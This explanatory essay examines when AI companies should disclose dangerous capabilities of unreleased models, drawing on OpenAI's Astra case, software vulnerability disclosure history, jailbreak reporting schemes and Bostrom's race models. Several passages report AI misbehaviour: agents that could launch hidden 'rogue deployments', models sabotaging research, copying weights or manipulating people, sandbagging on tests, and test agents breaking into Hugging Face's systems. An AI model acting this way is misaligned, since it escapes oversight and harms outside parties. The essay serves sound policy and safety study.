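# When and how AI companies should disclose that an unreleased model may be dangerous

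## What a company can disclose about an unreleased model, to whom and when

An AI company usually has a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time, its staff test the model and may find that it can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computer systems or help an amateur produce a known biological weapon. The company must then decide whether to tell anyone outside, how soon, and how much. An unreleased model here means a trained or partly trained model that the public cannot use, though employees or selected partners may already be using it.

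On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the highest danger level the company recognises in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. OpenAI released the model two days later with a *Safety overview* (2026), so outsiders had 27 days' notice before the release. Whether that notice was early or late depends on when the danger began, which the release date does not reliably show.

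### From forecast to release

Before training starts, engineers can estimate a model's abilities by extrapolating from the scores of earlier models and the computing power they plan to use. They have no model to test yet, and their estimate of any particular ability may be wrong.

During training, developers can test the partly trained model instead of relying on the trend. OpenAI reported in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it had built tests for dangerous capabilities that run during training and give "early and regular snapshots" of a model's abilities. At this stage, the company knows roughly what the finished model will be able to do.

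The company then runs fuller tests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), these begin with automated tests, each with a warning score that the company set beforehand, and may go on to "deep dives", in which experts probe the model by hand or outside evaluators run longer studies. The company still has to judge what the results mean outside the test.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can start before development is over. Staff may use the model for coding, research, or producing training data for its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) calls these "privileged tasks" because they shape the company's own research and infrastructure. Through daily use, the company learns things that a short test may miss, such as how the model behaves on long, unsupervised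 tasks. Outsiders learn very little about internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described its governance as apparently absent, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found that far less was known about internal deployment decisions than about public releases.

Next, the company may give access to the model to partners such as government testers, independent evaluators, or firms that want to find vulnerabilities in their own software. This provides findings from people who do not work for the company, but the company no longer has sole control over what stays secret.

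The company then either releases the model publicly or withdraws it. A public release usually comes with a system card, the document in which a company reports a model's test results and safeguards. A company that withdraws a model may have just as much to report, but without a launch it lacks the usual occasion to publish a system card.

### Confirmed, suspected and forecast crossings

Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework. The core of a framework is the capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which the company or a law requires stronger safeguards or a report.

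OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger, and the company must have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a goal.

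A company can disclose that a model has crossed such a threshold, that it may have crossed it, or that the company expects future models to cross it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported a confirmed crossing after concluding that Astra met the definition. On 7 August, it had reported a suspected crossing, in which tests don't establish whether a model is above or below the threshold. In June 2025, it published a forecast that upcoming models would reach High in biology.

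OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for work on safeguards to begin when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal verdict. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, while Astra's status was open, OpenAI stopped any Astra work that did not meet its new security rules and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The framework's promise to publish results, however, applies to "major deployments", so OpenAI could have kept quiet about Astra until launch.

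Settling the matter took more than three weeks, partly because tests saturate. Once the best models score near full marks, a test can no longer separate a strong model from a much stronger one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test couldn't show how much further the model could go. Astra might also have seen some of the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, all of them made public only that summer. Microsoft tries to avoid saturation by choosing tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, a rule quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A test can stop meeting that rule within a model generation or two.

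A low score is no more reliable, because somebody who writes better instructions for the same model, or connects it to better tools, may get a higher score months later. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A finding that a model is below the threshold can become wrong even if nobody retrains the model. Some models may also do worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging.

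The wording also requires judgment, because no benchmark measures "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. They based their judgment on those results and the benchmark scores, but another team could have asked for more evidence. Measurement is a problem outside cybersecurity too. METR reports that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

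### Trigger, recipient and content level

A company that means to disclose something has to settle what sets the disclosure off, who receives it, and how much it contains.

The trigger is the event or date that makes a disclosure due. It can be a test result, the start of internal deployment, public release or the end of a quarter. California's SB 53 sets a quarterly schedule for summaries of internal risk. Charnock and colleagues write that a fixed date is easier to enforce and check, while a trigger tied to events yields more informative reports but relies on the company to notice and admit that something has changed. They propose combining the two, with a report after every significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days.

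Recipients include governments, outside evaluators, defenders (the people who maintain and protect vulnerable systems), other companies and the public. A company can warn several of them by different routes. OpenAI told the public about Astra on its website. It also voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay the model, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Each new recipient is another place where an attacker could steal the information. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 report that attackers took one of its access keys, which was for models already public, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

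The content level is how much the recipient learns. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can take over a popular mail server.

| Content level | What the company discloses | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A concern exists | "Early results from a model in development worry us, and we have tightened security around it." |
| 2 | The domain and the threshold | "The concern is cybersecurity. The model may have crossed our line for breaking into well-defended systems without human help." |
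| 3 | Test scores | "The model took control of a fully updated mail server in 14 of 40 attempts. Our previous model failed all 40." |
| 4 | Test methods and safeguards | "Each attempt ran for six hours on a sealed network, with standard tools and no hints. Thirty employees have access, and a monitor checks every command." |
| 5 | Details that allow replication | The testers' exact instructions, the software that linked the model to its tools, and the flaws in the mail server. |

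Level 1 gives an outsider almost nothing to act on. At level 2, governments and the operators of mail servers can start to prepare. The scores at level 3 help them judge how serious the danger is, but also let a rival see how far behind it is. The methods at level 4 let an expert check whether the test measured what the company thinks it measured, but an intruder could also use them to learn about the monitor. Publishing level 5 on a public website would be reckless, but the maker of the mail server needs part of it to repair the flaws.

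So the right level of detail depends on the recipient. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a tiered arrangement, with general findings for a wide audience and detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Charnock and colleagues likewise want a high-level public report alongside a confidential one for regulators or evaluators. They judge that four disclosures, none of them test scores, offer the most benefit for the least burden: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models broadly differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

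Real announcements do not follow the levels in order. OpenAI's August notice gave the domain, the threshold and a list of safeguards, but no scores. The September post added scores and an outline of the methods. During those tests, Astra had also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, and told the public only that they existed.

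### How an unreleased model can do harm

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, argues that a powerful model can endanger the public in three ways while it is still on the company's own computers. Testing before sale suits cars and children's toys, where the main risk falls on the buyer. If a model could hurt nobody until customers had it, a company could reasonably wait until the system card to disclose everything.

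Somebody may steal an unreleased model. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A company can end the risks of public access and internal use by stopping both, but the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist.

Employees may also misuse an unreleased model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR added that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. A test run after internal use has begun does nothing to prevent this.

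Finally, the model itself may sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or manipulate people into helping it. METR thought this could happen even during training.

In early 2025 the last of these rested mostly on reasoning, but by 2026 there was evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though the agents could not have made them highly robust against countermeasures. This was a judgment about what could have happened, and it came from a voluntary exercise that any company could leave without public notice. That summer, agents that OpenAI was running through a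 cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The harm came from testing, with no customer involved. In August, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

METR concluded that companies should forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous ones before using it widely inside the company. It also called on them to secure the weights and monitor what staff and models do. It said they should publish policies explaining how they will decide whether to build larger models, how they will disclose dangerous capabilities and how they will limit the risks of internal use, and should protect employees who report violations.

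METR did not ask companies to publish everything. It conceded that transparency "does sometimes trade off against security", and that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret offers some protection, since thieves are less likely to target what they don't know about. It compared dangerous abilities to zero-day flaws, which are flaws that a software maker does not yet know about. A researcher who finds one can act responsibly without announcing it the same day, and METR thought the same holds for a company that discovers a dangerous ability, though it set no deadline for disclosure.

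### The case for early notice and the case against

Supporters of early notice argue first that it gives defenders time to act. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that companies send evidence of dangerous abilities to a clearing house, which would pass the important reports to whoever could respond, giving them as much time as possible. For example, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release, according to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026). Overseers need notice too. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that without reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Early statements also let anyone check what the company later says and does against what it said before. And METR holds that the public has a right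 to prepare. People who know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, for instance, can treat pictures with more suspicion.

One argument against disclosure is that it can help attackers. An announcement can tell thieves which company is worth robbing, and a description of the safeguards can help an intruder or a misbehaving model avoid them. The defenders' head start may also be shrinking. *The Oracle's Gambit* points out that other people's AI agents can now find the same flaws independently and cheaply. Disclosure may also lead rivals to speed up their research. Charnock and colleagues give the example of competitors who feel compelled to do so after a company reveals that it has shifted a large amount of computing power to internal use. They also note that a company that expects to publish bad findings may stop looking for them. Participants in the risk-modelling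 workshop worried about the legal exposure of anyone who describes a danger before a remedy exists. Warnings can also serve as advertising. OpenAI's post of 1 September declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical level, described it as more capable and more efficient than its predecessor, and promised that it would be available soon.

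## Before AI: how security researchers decide when to reveal a flaw

When METR compared dangerous abilities to zero-day flaws, it drew on a debate that software researchers have had since the 1980s. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can tell the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains it), tell everybody, or tell nobody. After years of conflict, most researchers now report flaws privately and set a date for publication.

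### From secrecy to deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of flaws since 1988. In its first decade it passed them to vendors and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Vendors could delay fixes indefinitely, leaving customers exposed with no way of knowing it. Researchers who lost patience turned to full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw at once, often with working attack code. Many of them used Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Full disclosure warned users and embarrassed vendors, but it also gave the details to attackers, who read Bugtraq as well.

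The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). The rule still stands. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that a shorter period wouldn't help because a large organisation already finds 45 days hard to meet. It also explains that CERT/CC doesn't simply wait for a fix because, without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

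Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, began with the same frustration. Its researchers had let vendors decide when to disclose flaws for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The team settled on giving vendors 90 days before it disclosed a flaw, and in 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch.

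### From report to publication

Suppose a Project Zero researcher finds a flaw in a phone's video player on 1 March. Under the "90+30" rule, which applied until November 2026, Project Zero sends the vendor a full technical description that day and warns that it will publish the details on 30 May if no fix has appeared. Until then the report is under embargo, so only the vendor and a few people at Project Zero can read it. The vendor reproduces the flaw, writes a patch, tests it and sends it to users. If the patch goes out on 10 April, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, on 10 May.

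If the vendor has not released a patch by 30 May, Project Zero publishes the details anyway. A vendor that commits to a fix within the next 14 days can get a grace period, but Project Zero still publishes the details by 29 June, day 120. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

The researcher can instead report the flaw to CERT/CC, an intermediary that decides whether to take the case, contacts the vendor, helps develop and test a patch, and helps notify other companies whose products contain the same code. CERT/CC would publish the flaw around 15 April unless the parties agreed on another date. It allows more time for a flaw that requires a change to a technical standard, and less for an especially serious threat.

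CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about who should hear about a flaw before it is made public. CERT/CC tells trusted people who can help with the solution, including unaffected vendors and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk. Project Zero by default tells only the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about whom to include.

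Vendors have mostly met the 90-day deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 reports under the deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so by its count 95.5% were fixed in time. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and they have no comparison group. Vendors might have become faster anyway, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

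### Whether disclosure speeds patches or attacks

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues tested whether disclosing a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. After disclosure, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. Some of the difference after disclosure may come from the flaws themselves, because researchers don't choose at random which ones to publish early.

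Releasing a patch can increase attacks on the flaw it fixes. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with one. On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. When a flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks on it. When the flaw had been secret, attacks spiked after the patch and then gradually declined. A likely reason is that attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what the vendor repaired. Shipping a fix can therefore reveal a flaw even if the vendor's announcement doesn't describe it.

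*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) uses a much larger record, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper, the firms were clients of a security provider and the alerts dated from 2006 and 2007. The paper compares flaws published immediately with flaws that went through limited disclosure, and models how attacks spread, how soon a firm suffered its first one, and how many there were in total.

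Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms than attacks on flaws with limited disclosure. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra, writing for the LSE Business Review, took the earlier end as a sign that full disclosure had sped up defenders as well as attackers, and they declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better. Even when the total is the same, the harm can fall unevenly. A bank that installs patches within a day may benefit from early publication, while a small clinic that installs them once a month would face the early attacks unprotected.

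The content of a disclosure matters as well as its date. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a study by Cyentia and the security vendor Kenna, used data from nearly 500 organisations on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. It found that when working attack code came out before the patch, exploitation began an average of 98 days earlier. Organisations also took about 10 days longer to fix those flaws, which is evidence against the idea that public attack code makes people patch faster. This doesn't contradict the 2010 result, because Arora and colleagues measured how fast vendors write patches, while Cyentia measured how fast customers install them. Among exploited flaws, those with public attack code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as those without. The code can't explain all of that gap, since people tend to write attack code for the flaws most worth attacking.

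Attack code is the most extreme level of content, level 5. These studies did not test what happens when a researcher announces only that a flaw exists. Project Zero began trying such announcements in July 2025.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

A phone contains code from many companies. If a chipmaker fixes a flaw in its graphics driver, the phone's owner stays exposed until the phone's manufacturer builds the fix into an update and the owner installs it. Willis (2025) named the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap" when announcing Project Zero's Reporting Transparency trial. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. A phone manufacturer that sees its chip supplier on the list can ask when to expect a fix. The technical details stay private until the usual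 time.

Willis denied that the notices would help attackers, because any complex program contains flaws and an attacker gains little from hearing about one more. Willis conceded that the notices could bring unwelcome attention to a vendor that supplies its users directly, since no other company is waiting for its fix.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but thought that notices without any indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also objected that Google was not neutral, because it benefits when its researchers lower confidence in competitors' products.

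Google's Project Zero publishes Google's own delays as well as other companies'. Its *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue flaws on 3 November 2026, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products. Its *Reporting Transparency 2025* page lists three flaws in BigWave, a video component in Pixel phones, that took about 200 days to fix.

It is harder to tell whether the notices have narrowed the patch gap, because Project Zero lacks most of the dates needed to show whether phone manufacturers have become quicker. It wanted to track each fix until it reached a user's device. By early November, vendors had closed 57 of the flaws reported in 2026, but for 46 of them Project Zero still listed the date when the first device received protection as "Unknown".

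### How AI shortened the deadlines

A 90-day embargo makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the internet security company Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for free. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes this and two other cases that Anand used to argue for shorter deadlines. In one, he used a language model to turn published patches for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour, a task that used to take experienced engineers days.

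The remaining case involved Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

People who manage embargoes were already under strain. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) described the position of someone who coordinates reports for large open-source projects. So many reports were arriving that handling them all in private was causing accidental leaks. Developers were also asking public AI services for help with flaws still under embargo. Stanley was tempted to make AI-found reports public at once so that more volunteers could help.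 Jacob Bachmeyer, quoted in Tarreau's reply in the same discussion (2026), argued for treating such flaws as already public, since a model will give a similar answer to the next person who asks a similar question.

Some of Stanley's colleagues defended the embargo. They argued that AI searches take time and money, so just because somebody could repeat one doesn't mean anybody has. They also estimated that new data took about six months to reach public models, longer than any embargo the projects allowed. Stanley kept the embargoes for the time being, but continued to urge colleagues to use them only when necessary.

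Project Zero changed its rule on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reported that the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Attackers could now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy, and Project Zero dropped them. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not there is a fix, and will cut that to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Under the 90-day limit, the time a vendor has to get a fix to users before the details appear depends on when it ships the fix, and ranges from 80 days if it ships on day 10 to one day if it ships on day 89.

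Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. Anthropic had allowed vendors 90 days, and had waited 45 days after a patch before giving full details. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will allow 30 days for the more severe ones and 45 for the rest. Like Project Zero, it cited the growing chance that somebody else will find the same flaw. But it will still wait 30 days after a patch before giving full details, so the two teams disagree about whether that delay protects anyone.

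Vendors will have to work much faster. Of the 57 flaws they closed in 2026 under Project Zero's trial, 38 took more than 30 days to fix and 21 took more than 60. At that pace, two thirds of the flaws would have become public under a 30-day deadline before they were fixed. Silvanovich cites the danger of exposing unfixed flaws as a reason to shorten the deadline gradually. Vendors had also warned that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible.

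### Where a dangerous model differs from a flaw

This system already works for some discoveries by unreleased models. When Astra found two unknown flaws during testing, OpenAI could report them to the software's maintainers as any researcher would. But Astra's ability to find more flaws is a different problem, because nobody can patch that ability.

OpenAI can restrict access to a model, train it to refuse requests, or delete it, but these steps affect only that model. If another company builds one like it, the owners of vulnerable systems are as exposed as before. Their protection depends on thousands of separate repairs. For a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, the equivalent of a patch might be better screening of DNA orders or a new vaccine, which could take years. Project Zero based its 90-day deadline on how long a good vendor needs to repair one flaw. There is no comparable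 figure for a dangerous ability, and no single moment when the repair is complete.

The AI company is also both the finder of the flaw and the maker of the product. A deadline works on a software vendor because someone outside the company knows about the flaw and will publish it even if the vendor objects. A company that finds a danger in its own unreleased model controls the evidence and the timetable, and has commercial reasons to wait. It is in a similar position to a vendor before deadlines existed, except that there may be no outside researcher who knows about the danger. An independent evaluator could take that role, but only if the company grants access on terms that leave the evaluator free to speak.

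When a browser has a flaw, its maker can send users a fix, often automatically. An AI company may have no such connection to the people a new model endangers. A water utility at risk, for example, may never have bought anything from the company. If the company doesn't know which utilities to contact, it has to warn them through a government, an industry body or a public announcement.

Finally, revealing only that a discovery exists can tell competitors more when it concerns an AI model than when it concerns a software flaw. Willis could argue that nobody is surprised to hear of another software flaw. But if a company announces that its model broke into a hardened browser without human help, competitors learn that this is possible and perhaps worth a larger investment. How much they learn depends on what they already expected. The company reveals little if its rivals are seeing the same rise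 in their own test scores, but more if it is the first to do something they thought impossible.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they have the skill and resources to apply it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

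These tests usually favor disclosing software flaws. Attackers may already know of the flaw, and a vendor can normally write a patch and send it to millions of machines in an update. Other weaknesses are harder to repair. If a system can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, for example, defenders have to change how people decide whom to trust. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers had adopted computer security's case for openness without establishing that the same conditions held for AI. They wanted the field to learn from a wider range of sciences and write rules for its own risks, but they didn't argue for secrecy in general.

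Their argument applies more to technical papers, which may give an attacker a method, than to warnings that name only the domain and the threshold. Attackers have also become more likely since 2020 to get the knowledge anyway, at least for software flaws. If the same becomes true of whole models, and a rival or freely downloadable system reaches a dangerous ability within months, a company that stays silent gains little security and leaves defenders less time to prepare.

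### Reporting chains for AI

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues propose a clearing house that adapts CERT/CC's arrangement to AI models. "Dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Developers and others, such as outside evaluators, can report to the clearing house voluntarily or because the law requires it. It might pass a report about a model that can take over mail servers to a cybersecurity agency and the servers' makers, and one about pathogens to health officials and companies that synthesise DNA.

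The clearing house would spare each company from working out whom to warn. It could also notice when several companies report the same ability, which none of them could see alone. But its list of dangerous unreleased models would attract thieves. And purely voluntary reporting can't address a company that keeps its results to itself, because outsiders have no report with which to start a disclosure deadline.

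Later schemes have concentrated on jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. These resemble ordinary software flaws much more closely, because an outsider can find one and the company can usually fix it. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the fix can reach every user at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies required researchers to sign confidentiality agreements for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Barton-Cooper had also emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

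Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to extend this to all developers. It would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a limited embargo. They have experience in this area and some interest in the outcome, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. Part of such a system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on companies choosing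 to respond.

The most useful practice to borrow for an unreleased model is announcing a problem before releasing the details. On the day a company sends a government body its full evidence that a model may have crossed a danger threshold, it could publish the domain concerned and the date by which it will say more, much as Project Zero does for flaws. It could also publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from the secret report, so that it can later prove the report existed at that time and hasn't changed. Anthropic did this for flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview. The company should set the date using a rule it adopted before it saw the results, so that it can't choose a longer wait because the results are bad.

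When a software maker stalls on fixing a flaw, an outside researcher can publish it. An AI company cannot provide that outside check on itself. It would take a law that requires the company to report the danger, or an evaluator whose contract lets it speak without the company's consent.

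## 2011–2020: Theories of secrecy and the staged release of GPT-2

Before 2019, the debate about what AI developers should reveal was mostly theoretical, because AI had no equivalent of the thousands of recorded flaws that software researchers could draw on when they argued about disclosure. Much of the debate came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019, OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2, which gave people a real case to argue about.

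### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it.

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create what Bostrom called a data hazard. Details that would let somebody repeat a dangerous test also belong in this category, as do a model's weights.

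An idea hazard is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without details. For example, a capable team that hears of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, because other people then know that trying to do it need not be a waste of effort. An announcement that a model can take over mail servers has this effect even if it includes no test scores.

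An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an attacker has to find an effective method among countless ways to do harm. Bostrom pointed out that defenders who talk mainly about viruses suggest to an attacker that viruses are a promising weapon. A company that names biology as its main worry about a new model could likewise point attackers toward biology, even if its announcement contains only textbook information.

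Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warned that somebody who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An AI company that abruptly stops discussing a well-known project may have the same problem.

Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. His categories can help a company check a draft announcement for dangerous content, but not decide whether to publish it. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a company can end its silence at any time but can't take back what it has published. This favours waiting when the company is unsure, provided that the delay does little harm. If defenders need two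 months to prepare and the company spends one of them deciding, they permanently lose half their preparation time.

### Openness about code, safety and abilities

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more, and concluded that it depends on what they share.

Sharing source code and scientific methods lets other developers catch up with the leader. Bostrom worried that a leader with close rivals can't pause without risking its lead. Suppose a team has built a very powerful system and needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. The team can take the six months if it is two years ahead, but if it is only one month ahead, a less careful team may overtake it. A close race also discourages safeguards that make a system slower or less capable.

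Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was good, as long as developers did not reveal too much else. Outside researchers may notice dangers that insiders miss. Developers are more likely to fool themselves about how safe a system is than about what it does, because safety is harder to measure.

Openness about capabilities means telling people what AI systems can do now and what developers expect them to do next. Bostrom thought this would help society prepare, and that better forecasts might bring more investment in safety when it was most needed. It would also help a government see when to intervene, or even to take over a project. He thought such intervention could be good or bad, depending partly on who would otherwise control the technology. The main drawback he saw was that openness might intensify the race.

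Bostrom noted that people who know a project's capabilities and plans can prepare without seeing its code or technical details. This supports warnings that give only the domain and the threshold. A developer might also tell only the audiences that it expects to respond constructively. Bostrom described a disagreement over this between technocrats, who fear that wide public debate would produce "more heat than light", and supporters of direct democracy, who don't want programmers, executives and officials to settle such matters among themselves.

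### A race between two teams

Bostrom's evidence that openness about capabilities might intensify a race was a mathematical model he had helped to write. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

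A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone.

Take two teams, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.3.

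If each team knows only its own capability, the best safety level is half that capability. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.65. A wins with a score of 0.75 to 0.65, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If both capabilities are public, B can see that it is only slightly behind. It considers A's success no better than a disaster, so it has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which raises its score to 1.3. To stay ahead, A must keep its score at about 1.3, which limits its safety level to 0.2, the gap between the two capabilities. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 80%.

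The same information can make a race safer if the teams are far apart. Suppose B's capability is 0.4. With private information, A would again choose 0.75, because it wouldn't know how weak B was. With public information, A could take every precaution and still win, and the chance of disaster would be zero.

Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the close races do more harm than the uneven ones do good:

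| What the two teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 1/3, or about 33% |
| Both capabilities | 5/12, or about 42% |

The zero in the table also follows from the teams' incentives. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time. If it lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. This risk cancels the gain, so the team has no reason to lower its safety level.

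These results depend on the numbers chosen. If *µ* and *e* are both 0.5, so that skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, the formulas give a 78% chance of disaster with private information and 67% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that public information can be safer in such cases. When Bostrom cited the model in 2017, he mentioned only that transparency would make the race worse.

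### When knowing a rival's position helps

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology and introduced a quantity called decisiveness, *m*, which measures how reliably a higher score brings victory. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

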